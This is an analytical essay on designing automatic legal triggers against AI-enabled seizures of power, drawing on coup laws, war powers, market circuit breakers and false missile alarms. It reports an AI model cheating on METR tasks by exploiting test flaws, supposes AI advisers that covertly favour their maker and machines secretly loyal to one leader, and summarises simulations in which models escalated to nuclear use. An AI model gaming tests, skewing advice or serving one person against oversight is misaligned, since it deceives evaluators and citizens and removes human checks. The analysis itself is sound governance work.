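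### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 24-hour rule

Measures of AI capability also depend on conventions, though they look more precise than measures of power. In METR's tests, a model sometimes cheats by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In a June 2026 post, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. It considered none of these figures robust.

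A law could bar any model with a time horizon above 24 hours from police and electoral work until the legislature has debated its use. GPT-5.6 Sol would be barred under two of the three conventions for scoring cheating, which put its time horizon at 71 and 270 hours, but not under the third, which puts it at 11.3 hours. One could argue that a model that cheats deserves no credit because it hasn't shown that it can do the task. But a model that is good at finding loopholes may be exactly the kind that legislators want to discuss before it runs an electoral commission. They could choose the convention when they write the law, but only if they foresee that cheating will matter.

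### When more data would help

The same rule has a different problem with Claude Opus 4.6, because METR's confidence interval for that model (5.3 to 60.6 hours) includes the 24-hour limit. This is ordinary measurement error, and testing the model on more long tasks would reduce it. A drafter could also make the trigger fire when the top of the interval passes 24 hours, which would cause more false alarms, or only when the bottom does, which would miss more cases.

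More tests would not settle how to score GPT-5.6 Sol, because two people could agree about what the model did in every run and still disagree about whether cheating counts as success. The dispute over democracy scores is partly similar, since a measure based on elections and one that includes press freedom can show different trends without either being wrong. Someone with the authority to settle such disputes has to do so, preferably before anyone knows which side the decision will help.

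Manipulation is harder to deal with than random error, because someone is choosing the errors. Suppose nine inspectors independently check whether AI systems are running the electoral commission, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if all nine rely on a staffing list that the leader's office has falsified, they will all be wrong, and adding more inspectors who use the same list won't help.

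People can also adapt to a test once they know about it. One method of detecting electoral fraud looks for suspicious patterns of digits in local results, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Knutsen and colleagues note that after researchers discuss the method publicly, officials can randomise the digits, making the test less useful over time. An indicator written into law could have the same problem, since it is usually public from the start.

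80,000 Hours describes several ways AI could make this problem worse. People in AI companies and governments who want more power have an incentive to hide what they are doing, and even honest companies may struggle to share information about their systems without leaking something sensitive. As events speed up, people may also rely more on AI advisers to explain them. The advisers could subtly favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody noticed that training had skewed them. In the fictional Apex scenario, the company's AI systems quietly advance its interests, and outsiders' weaker models can't detect the traces this leaves. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about Apex's merger, the advisers argue persuasively that it serves the national interest.

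In that scenario a trigger could fail at two points, because Apex supplies both the data for the indicator and the adviser that helps the executor interpret it. A second opinion from the same company's model would add almost nothing. 80,000 Hours presents these mechanisms as tentative, says that few people have studied them, and acknowledges that humans may be fairly hard to manipulate. But the risk doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion, since someone could falsify a staffing list without AI.

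### Missed elections and defied court orders

One reply is to tie triggers to discrete legal events instead of scores, such as a missed election, a closed legislature or a defied court order. Such events have dates, and a missed election would be very hard for a leader to hide and almost as hard for his rivals to fake. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) notes that event data show in detail how erosion happens but are hard to combine into comparisons between countries. A trigger doesn't need to compare countries, so this weakness hardly matters here.

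Term limits are a good example because the date a leader must leave office is known years in advance. Little and Meng cite a dataset of 234 cases between 2000 and 2018 in which a leader reached the end of a term and could not lawfully run again. In 60 of them the leader made a serious attempt to stay, and 34 attempts succeeded. Some attempts left the written limit unchanged, such as those that got a court to reinterpret it. A trigger that fires only when a leader breaks the law would miss a leader whose judges had declared his next term lawful. All 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or partly authoritarian countries, so they are weak evidence of how such a trigger would work in an established democracy.

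Other events are less clear than they sound. A government that defies a court order rarely admits it. More often it says it is appealing or has complied in its own way, and somebody then has to rule on whether it has complied. American officials have argued similarly over what counts as a "coup" under the law on foreign aid. Defiance of a court order is still a better trigger than most, because a court that remains independent can rule on whether its own orders were defied.

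The larger problem is how much AI-enabled entrenchment would happen before any such event or without one. The table applies the test to cases and scenarios described earlier.

| Case or scenario | First clear legal event | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | The declaration of martial law | Hours |
| The recess case | The postponed election in week five | About a week |
| Robots secretly loyal to the head of an AI company | The coup itself, or a sign just before it | A day at most |
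| Apex AI | None, because elections go ahead as usual | No alarm |
| Hadshar's oligarchs, who steer the choice of candidates | None | No alarm |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | No alarm |

Three of the six scenarios never set off the alarm, and in a fourth the alarm almost certainly comes too late. We can't infer real frequencies from these proportions, because the writers invented most of the scenarios to illustrate particular dangers. But some evidence suggests that open seizures by outsiders have become a smaller part of the problem. According to research by the political scientist Milan Svolik, which Little and Meng cite, leaders already in office were responsible for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and, more recently, for about 90%, while the share due to military coups fell substantially. Some of those leaders acted abruptly, as Fujimori did, but a leader in office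 can also proceed by small steps that are each lawful.

A law could reduce this gap by creating events that would not otherwise occur. For example, it could require independent inspectors to certify any AI system before it takes over senior work in the police command or the electoral commission. It could also recall the legislature if a system starts work without a certificate. In the recess case, the recall would then happen in week one instead of week five. It would depend only on whether the certificate existed, so nobody would have to decide whether the efficiency programme was a power grab.

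The leader could still appoint friendly inspectors, use a system whose loyalty to him inspectors can't detect with their tests, or evade the rule by keeping officials on as signatories. Some ministries would also set off the trigger by forgetting the paperwork, which is another reason it should lead to nothing harsher than a recall.

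## What happened when responses were written into law in advance

A missed election is a clearer signal than a democracy score, but somebody still has to acknowledge it and carry out the response. Lawmakers have written rules that prescribe responses in advance for decades, so there is some evidence of how the people responsible for carrying them out behave when the rules are triggered. None of the four rules below was written with AI in mind, and only two concern seizures of power.

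| Rule | What sets it off | Who decides that it has happened | Time to action | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on aid after coups | Soldiers depose an elected leader | The State Department | No deadline | A national-security waiver; humanitarian, counterterrorism and democracy aid |
| African Union suspension | A government takes power unconstitutionally | A council of 15 member states | No fixed deadline | None in writing, but the council can decline to act |
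| US War Powers clock | The president sends forces into "hostilities" | In practice, the president | 60 days, or up to 90 if troops need longer to leave safely | Congress authorises the operation |
| US hazardous-waste bans | A regulator fails to act by a set date | Nobody | None, since the ban starts on the date | Extensions where treatment plants are scarce |

### Avoiding the word "coup"

Congress first wrote the aid ban into the budget for 1985, when it applied only to El Salvador, and extended it to every country a year later. The current version, Section 7008 of the annual foreign aid act, stops most aid to a government if the country's "duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup d'etat or decree". It also covers coups in which the military plays a decisive role. Aid can resume only after a democratically elected government takes office.

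The aid cut-off needs no new vote in Congress, but it needs a finding that a coup has occurred. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) points out that the law sets no deadline or required form for this finding. The State Department makes the finding and also runs the diplomacy that it would disrupt.

Honduran soldiers arrested their president in June 2009 and flew him out of the country. The State Department called this a coup but not a "military coup", citing complications such as support from the legislature and courts. Officials still suspended aid, but at their own discretion, so they could restart programmes when they chose. Congress later changed the provision's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état".

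On July 3, 2013, Egypt's army deposed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid. The State Department never decided whether a coup had taken place, and its spokeswoman said the law did not require it to decide. A better definition of a coup would therefore not have helped. From the next budget onwards, Congress let aid continue, with conditions, despite the ban on aid after coups.

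The same problem unfolded more slowly in Niger. The United States had provided more than $500 million in military equipment and training and ran surveillance flights from two bases there, according to Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts. Soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum on July 26, 2023. American officials paused some aid but avoided calling it a coup until October 10, 76 days after the detention. The junta did not restore Bazoum, and in 2024 it told the American troops to leave.

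By contrast, the State Department made its finding one day after Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, when very little American aid went to Myanmar's government. These three cases suggest that officials delay longer when they have more to lose from the finding. In Niger, officials also had a legitimate reason to wait, because they hoped to negotiate Bazoum's return and a finding would have been hard to undo.

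Congress tried to soften the consequences of the finding by adding a waiver in the 2023 budget, which lets the Secretary of State continue particular programmes for national security reasons. The Congressional Research Service reports that the State Department first used it in 2024, to keep up maritime security aid to Gabon after a coup there. An exception like this weakens the response, but it could make those who must carry it out more willing to admit that the trigger has been met. The evidence for that is thin, since officials had made several findings before the waiver existed.

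### Two days for Egypt, never for Chad

The African Union's founding treaty bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from participating in the Union's activities. A later charter also covers presidents who refuse to leave after losing an election, or who change the constitution to prevent a democratic change of government. The Peace and Security Council, made up of fifteen member states, decides whether to suspend a country.

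The Council suspended Egypt two days after Morsi's fall, even though Egypt was one of the Union's largest funders. Union rules bar coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore constitutional rule, but the Council readmitted Egypt in June 2014, after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, won the presidency.

In Zimbabwe in November 2017, soldiers confined President Robert Mugabe to his home while a general said on television that this was not a military takeover. The ruling party dismissed Mugabe as its leader, parliament began to impeach him, and he resigned. The African Union's chairman first said that the events looked like a coup, but the Union welcomed the resignation and did not suspend Zimbabwe. The generals had left the final steps to civilians, which gave outsiders a reason not to call it a coup.

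Chad's case was much clearer. When President Idriss Déby died in April 2021, a military council under his son Mahamat took power and bypassed the head of the National Assembly, who was next in line. The Peace and Security Council sent investigators and then decided not to suspend Chad. It asked for an 18-month transition and for the junta's members to stay out of the next election, but Mahamat Déby ran in 2024 and won. The regional fight against jihadist groups relied heavily on Chad's army, and a former Chadian foreign minister headed the Union's Commission. The Council may have had other reasons, but the text of the rule does not seem to explain why it treated Chad and Egypt differently.

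Both rules also work better against soldiers than against leaders already in office, who are the main concern in AI-enabled entrenchment. In 2009, Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, dissolved parliament and the constitutional court and extended his term. The African Union did not suspend Niger for this, but it suspended the country within a day after soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. The American law doesn't cover self-coups. The State Department cited the extension of Tandja's term as a sign that he was no longer "duly elected", so overthrowing him did not trigger the ban.

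No one has settled whether such rules deter coups. The Congressional Research Service lists deterrence, and how to measure it, among the questions Congress might examine. Soldiers carried out eight successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and August 2023, not counting Chad's, while both rules were in force. There might have been more without the rules. Still, anyone plotting a coup could see from the record that the penalty depends heavily on how useful his country is to those who impose it.

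### Sixty days

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has a deadline, which the coup rules lack. A president who sends American forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days of the report, unless Congress authorises it. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need them to withdraw safely. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* stresses that the deadline binds him even if Congress does nothing. In theory, he cannot delay the deadline by failing to report, because the 60 days then run from when the report was due.

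Congress did not define "hostilities". A House committee explained at the time that the word included confrontations in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Since 1975, the executive branch has preferred to limit the word to situations in which American units are actively exchanging fire with an enemy.

In 2011, President Obama reported to Congress that American forces had joined the bombing of Libya. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in May, his administration argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities. It said that American forces had a limited supporting role, faced little danger, used limited military means and, with no troops on the ground, were unlikely to be drawn into a wider war. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive normally follows, disagreed. The Senate Foreign Relations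 Committee also rejected the argument, but the campaign continued until the end of October.

The Trump administration went further in November 2025 to justify its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. According to Just Security, an official argued that the strikes were not hostilities because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any Americans. This argument matters to anyone drafting laws about AI, because if the clock starts only when a country's own soldiers are in danger, a president with an army of machines could fight for years without starting it.

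The clearest test began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. President Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2, so the 60-day deadline fell on May 1. In a letter to Congress that day, Trump stated that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7 (Anderson, 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). But at an event in Florida the same day, he said, "We're in a war". The US Navy was also blockading Iran's ports and had disabled an Iranian ship with gunfire on April 19.

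When fighting resumed in July, the administration reportedly claimed that it was a new conflict with a new 60-day limit. Rep. John Larson's office called that claim legally baseless. Earlier presidents had also divided long campaigns into separate incidents. This tactic resembles that of the patient leader who hands over 9% of senior posts every thirty days, except that a president who reclassifies a war doesn't have to slow down.

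Majorities in Congress then tried to stop the war themselves. On June 23, the Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution that the House had already passed. Both chambers had passed withdrawal resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but those needed the president's signature and Trump vetoed them. This one was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). It was the first that both chambers had passed under the 1973 law. The White House replied that the resolution had no force of law and had passed only because two Republicans were absent. Republican senators reversed course the next day, after Trump berated them over lunch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). The Senate rejected another such resolution 48–51 on November 19, which was 202 days after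 the deadline (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*).

The clock failed as an automatic response because the president had to carry it out and was also the person it was supposed to restrain, so it could fail without anyone capturing him. Anderson writes that the main thing compelling compliance is "the President's own sense of his constitutional duty to abide by the law".

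The deadline may have worked better at starting deliberation. In *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026), Anderson lists the missed deadline among the reasons a few legislators changed sides, along with the war's unpopularity and some Republicans' primary defeats. The deadline also led Trump to admit in writing that hostilities had begun on February 28. Presidents usually avoid such admissions, according to an expert in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*. These effects were real but slow, and a leader who needed six weeks to entrench himself would have finished before the first deadline.

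### A ban that needed no finding

By 1984, many members of Congress had lost patience with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had been slow to write rules on hazardous waste. They put statutory defaults, nicknamed "hammers", into the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*. If the EPA did not decide by a set date how companies could safely dispose of a waste on land, nobody could dispose of it there.

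One ban was set to take effect 32 months after November 8, 1984, according to the copy of the US Code at CustomsMobile. Deadlines for different groups of waste ran from 24 to 66 months. For two of the groups, Congress set a milder default that still let a company use a landfill meeting stricter standards if it certified that no practical treatment was available.

Anyone could check whether the date had passed and whether the EPA had published a decision. Nobody had to declare that the waste was dangerous or that the EPA had been negligent. The War Powers clock also has a fixed length, but it starts and stops with "hostilities", a term the president interprets.

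The defaults also gave companies that needed landfills good reason to want the EPA to finish its work on time. Under an ordinary deadline, a company that disliked a coming rule benefited if the EPA was slow, but after 1984 these companies faced a total ban if the EPA missed the final deadline.

The EPA mostly met its deadlines. It published its rule on solvents and dioxins on November 7, 1986, one day before the ban would have begun. It missed the deadline for some later wastes, and the milder default took effect. Officials signed the rule for the last group on May 8, 1990, the final deadline, and the article *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* gives June 1 as the date the EPA published it. The rush may have weakened the rule, since a federal appeals court struck down parts of it in 1992.

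This is the strongest example in favour of automatic responses, and *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) proposes the same device for an AI regulator. But some of the conditions that helped it succeed would be missing in a power grab. The waste producers and landfill operators who had to obey the ban faced fines, prison or lawsuits if they ignored it, and none of them commanded the police. The courts were also willing to hear disputes about waste, whereas they have usually refused to hear disputes about wars.

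The defaults protected against an agency's inaction much better than against its bad decisions. A regulator who wanted to help the industry could have kept the ban from ever starting by publishing lenient standards on time. An inspector who favored the party being inspected could defeat a rule on AI certificates in the same way.

Congress also had to know a great deal about the subject. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* notes that much of the statute reads like an agency's regulations, even specifying the control technologies companies had to use. Members could draw on eight years of experience with the earlier waste law. No legislature has comparable experience with AI in a police command.

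### Who may carry out a trigger in the United States

In the recess case, the clerk of the legislature summons its members. An American law could probably give a clerk the same job, because each chamber of Congress controls its own proceedings. But the Supreme Court has ruled out most of the obvious candidates for carrying out any response that changes what people outside Congress may do.

The executive allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country after his student visa expired, but the House overruled that decision under a statute that let either chamber of Congress do so alone. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. A congressional committee therefore could not freeze an agency's use of AI systems by its own vote.

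*Chadha* probably also disabled the part of the War Powers Resolution that was meant to let both chambers end a war without the president's signature. Congress can still pass a binding measure, but overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Just Security objects that the Constitution requires a majority of Congress to authorise a war, but stopping one that a president has started now takes far more than a majority.

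*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a budget law that worked much like an automatic response. If the projected deficit exceeded a yearly target by too much, the law required spending cuts to make up the difference. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, calculated the cuts, and the president had to order them without changes. The Court objected to the Comptroller General's role because Congress could remove him, and it held that an official who answers to Congress may not execute the law. It counted the calculation as executing the law because he had to interpret the statute and use judgment about the economy. Congress then approved that year's cuts by an ordinary vote, using a fallback it had written into the law for this situation. In 1987, it gave the calculation to the president's budget office.

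After *Bowsher*, Congress could still hope to use officials whom neither it nor the president could easily dismiss. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, largely removed that option. The Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected them. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The majority argued that executive power belongs to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him, and voters can then hold him responsible for what those officials do. But if a president is trying to escape accountability to voters, the same rule gives him control over the officials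 who are supposed to carry out the response.

The Federal Reserve remains an exception for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Fed's board while her lawsuit continues (Texas Standard). The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding board members' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) gives a narrower reason, that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case. On either reading, a new office for monitoring AI would have no such history to rely on.

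A drafter still has a few options, because the majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions (Democracy Docket). Such an agency could count how many police posts AI systems have taken over and publish the figure, but it could not order the police to stop. Independent detection is therefore easier to arrange than independent execution. It would often be more useful too, since detection caused the longest delay in the Australian case.

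Congress could also assign the trigger to a minor official with one narrow duty, such as declaring that a count has passed a threshold. The Court had previously allowed Congress to protect "inferior officers" from dismissal if they have limited duties and make no policy, and the Constitution lets Congress have courts appoint them. But *Slaughter* left open whether the president can now dismiss such officers directly, so the question would probably reach the courts just when the trigger fired.

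Congress can also make it harder for an agency to act by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, so that the agency could not approve AI systems for sensitive work without several members' consent. If the president dismissed the members who objected, the agency might lose its quorum and be unable to approve anything. This is useful when inaction is the safe outcome, but it makes things worse if the agency is supposed to carry out a rescue.

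So no ordinary American agency can now be securely independent of both Congress and the president while enforcing a response against others. The Constitution does make federal judges independent of both.

### Courts, states and foreign governments

US federal judges serve for life, and courts can act quickly. The UK Supreme Court voided Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament in less than a month. But a court has to wait for someone to sue, and even then it may not rule on the main question. American courts have dismissed suits over the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit without deciding whether the president broke the law. Some judges held that Congress and the president should settle such disputes, and others found that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury of their own.

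Anderson thinks the courts may become more willing to rule. In 2012, the Supreme Court held that judges should decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. Courts have also hinted that they might step in if Congress clearly opposed the president, as it did in June 2026. Soldiers facing deployment are the most likely plaintiffs, because courts accepted such cases during the Vietnam War. In July, two House members proposed that the House itself sue (Office of Rep. John Larson, *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court*, 2026). In September, the advocacy group NIAC Action filed a suit (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*, 2026). Even if a suit succeeded, enforcement would be a problem, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department.

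A drafter could shorten the wait by naming in the statute who may sue and setting a deadline for a ruling. Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff have suffered an injury, but it can choose plaintiffs who will meet it, such as the officials whom AI systems replace.

American states are harder for a president to capture than federal agencies. They have their own police and prosecutors and run elections, so a president could not postpone a vote as easily as the leader in the recess case. But the Supreme Court confirmed in 1997 that Congress cannot order state officials to administer a federal programme, so a federal trigger could only invite them to help. Some would probably refuse because they supported the president. Germany's ban on political uniforms failed in 1932 partly because its states disagreed in this way. States also cannot switch off a federal payment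 system or command the army.

A leader has no power to dismiss foreign governments, but the coup cases show that those governments have interests of their own. Their responses are also mostly limited to withholding money or recognition. That could hurt a poor country whose government depends on aid, but it might hardly affect a leader with a large economy and a loyal AI workforce.

Several executors would be harder to capture than one, though the rule for combining their decisions matters. Suppose three executors decide independently, and each has a 70% chance of acting on a correct trigger in time and a 10% chance of acting on a false one.

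| Rule | Correct triggers carried out | False triggers carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One executor alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |

Requiring two of three executors to act improves on a single executor in both columns, but a leader who captures two of them can block the response every time it is correctly triggered. If any one of the three can act alone, he would have to capture all three to block the response but only one to use it against a rival. That rule is therefore tolerable for a summons but dangerous for removal from office.

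The executors also have to be independent in practice. Three agencies provide little more protection than one if the president can dismiss all their heads at once. A court, a group of state governments and an officer of Congress would be much harder to capture together, because their officials hold office on different terms and no single person pays them all.

Congress's power over spending already combines a fixed deadline with reliance on many officials to carry it out. Federal agencies may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and much of that authority expires every year. In November 2026, some Democrats wanted to use the next spending deadline, December 11, to cut off money for the Iran war. According to CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war*, others in the party feared that this would shut down services people rely on without ending the war. Anderson told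 CBS that even an explicit ban on funding would raise the question of whether the president would obey it. To defy a ban, the president would need many officials to keep authorising and making illegal payments, and any of them might refuse. That protection would largely disappear if the payments were made by AI systems that obeyed only him.

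## What fast measures do when they are wrong

The officials in the last section mostly kept their triggers from taking effect by stalling or redefining a word. An executor that never hesitates would avoid this failure but would also act on every false signal. Stock exchanges and missile-warning centres have long dealt with signals that arrive faster than people can check them, and governments have sometimes frozen money or technology within a day.

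### A five-second pause

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a fund manager's computer program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The two US market regulators reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

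At 2:45 p.m., software at the Chicago exchange calculated that the next trades would move the price too far and paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover, and some briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% below its previous close, then regained most of the loss within about twenty minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

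The United States introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, but this fall was too small to trigger them. Regulators afterwards lowered the thresholds for those halts and added limits for individual shares. Since 2013, exchanges have not allowed a share to trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day.

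A trading halt is close to the ideal case for an automatic response. It is brief and ends without anyone's permission. It applies equally to buyers and sellers, and they keep what they own. If the alarm was false, most of them have lost a few minutes. In 2010, plenty of people with money were also willing to buy at a sensible price once they had time to look. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had worked as intended.

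### Halts that fed on themselves

The limits for individual shares did worse on August 24, 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 securities. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or had stopped trading, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth and held back from trading them. The funds fell further and hit their own limits, and some traded more than 20% below the value of what they held.

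Each of those halts followed a reasonable rule, but hundreds of them interacted and caused the damage. Designers who test one trigger at a time can easily miss such interactions. If a country froze its payment system and its electoral commission's computers under two separate rules, it might find that neither could restart until the other did.

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, and lasted four trading days. A 5% fall in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day. On January 7, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the loss reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. Trading ended before 10 a.m., and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

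Traders had rushed to sell because they feared being locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a formal model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the level that triggers a halt, and the market is more likely to reach that level than it would be without a breaker. Chinese shares were also falling that week for other reasons, including a weakening currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. China had set its two thresholds only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt everyone knew the second was near. The American halts of March 2020 set off no comparable rush to sell, so the effect depends a good deal on the breaker's design.

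A political trigger could cause the same rush. If a law freezes the installation of AI systems once they hold a tenth of senior police posts, a ministry with an innocent programme has reason to finish installing its systems before the freeze. That rush would look like a power grab and make the freeze come sooner.

### Three false missile attacks

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, and none had detected a missile.

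In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip made NORAD's computers send out false counts of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the counts kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors again showed no missiles.

The third alarm came shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning centre near Moscow received satellite reports of one American launch, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the attack. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have reached the same conclusion, so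 the evidence does not support the common claim that he single-handedly prevented a war.

The delay was useful in all three cases because people used it to consult instruments that did not depend on the faulty one and to ask whether the attack made sense, which no warning system was built to do. The American forces also separated reversible steps from irreversible ones. They sent up aircraft at once because the aircraft could land again, but they waited to decide whether to retaliate. An automatic recall of a legislature, followed by a vote on anything more serious, has the same structure.

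Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that decision timelines measured in hours helped keep the Cold War's proxy conflicts from becoming wars between the great powers. They expect AI to shorten those timelines and describe the earlier record as "sometimes barely successful". The three false alarms left people only minutes to decide, which was enough. But we can't tell from three alarms that ended harmlessly how often it is safe to wait. In a real attack, the same six minutes would have taken about a fifth of a missile's flight time.

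Political institutions also have fewer independent sources to check against. NORAD's officers could telephone a radar station that had no reason to deceive them, but a court that doubts the figures on police staffing may have nobody to ask except the office that produced them.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI systems could supply the missing deliberation by weighing a case in seconds, either advising an executor or acting as one. Researchers have tested how language models behave in fictional international crises. These tests offer some evidence of how models judge when to act against an opponent, although the crises are not domestic power struggles.

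In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. The experiment covered five models, all now long obsolete, and three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even in the calm world. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained to follow instructions or behave safely.

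For their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for advice on 400 scenarios written by experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation less often than Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models also often recommended milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. That would be a serious defect in an executor, which should treat the same conduct the same way whichever party is in power.

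In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to surrender or make a real concession, although the rules allowed it. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a fixed deadline. Most triggers involve a deadline, so designers should know how a model behaves as one approaches.

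These results cannot predict what a government's AI adviser would do. Twenty-one games are very few, the models may have treated them as fiction, and offering many violent options makes violent choices more likely. Newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the results from 2024 to 2026 give no reason to assume that a model deliberating in place of humans would be as cautious as Petrov was.

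### Canada's frozen accounts

Early in 2022, truck drivers and others protesting COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa for about three weeks and closed several border crossings. Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on February 14. An order the next day required banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part in the illegal blockades. The banks did not need a court order, and their customers could not sue them for complying in good faith. The banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million, using names that came mostly from the police.

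Police cleared Ottawa that weekend. The banks began unfreezing accounts in the following days and had unfrozen most of them by February 24, so typical owners went without their money for about a week or less. The government revoked the emergency on February 23.

The law required a public inquiry. Its head, Justice Paul Rouleau, reluctantly concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold. He thought the freezes had encouraged protesters to leave, but he criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts back once they had left. Some relatives who shared an account with a protester also lost access. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable and that the financial measures had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal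 upheld his decision in January 2026.

The owners therefore lost access to their money for days, but waited almost two years for a court to rule on whether the freeze was lawful and almost four for the appeal. The freeze ended early only because the government chose to lift it. A government that wanted to keep its critics without money could have left the freeze in place until the courts ruled, and by then those critics would have missed many months of rent.

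The cabinet weighed the case and the House of Commons voted 185 to 151 to confirm the emergency, so this was not strictly an automatic response. The blockades also harmed residents and trade. But the individual freezes cut people off from their money before any hearing, which is what worries critics of triggers.

### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter freezing its AI models. The freeze is closer to the kind of measure someone might want to use against an AI-enabled power grab.

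| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected cyber-defenders |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | The department exempts some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 |
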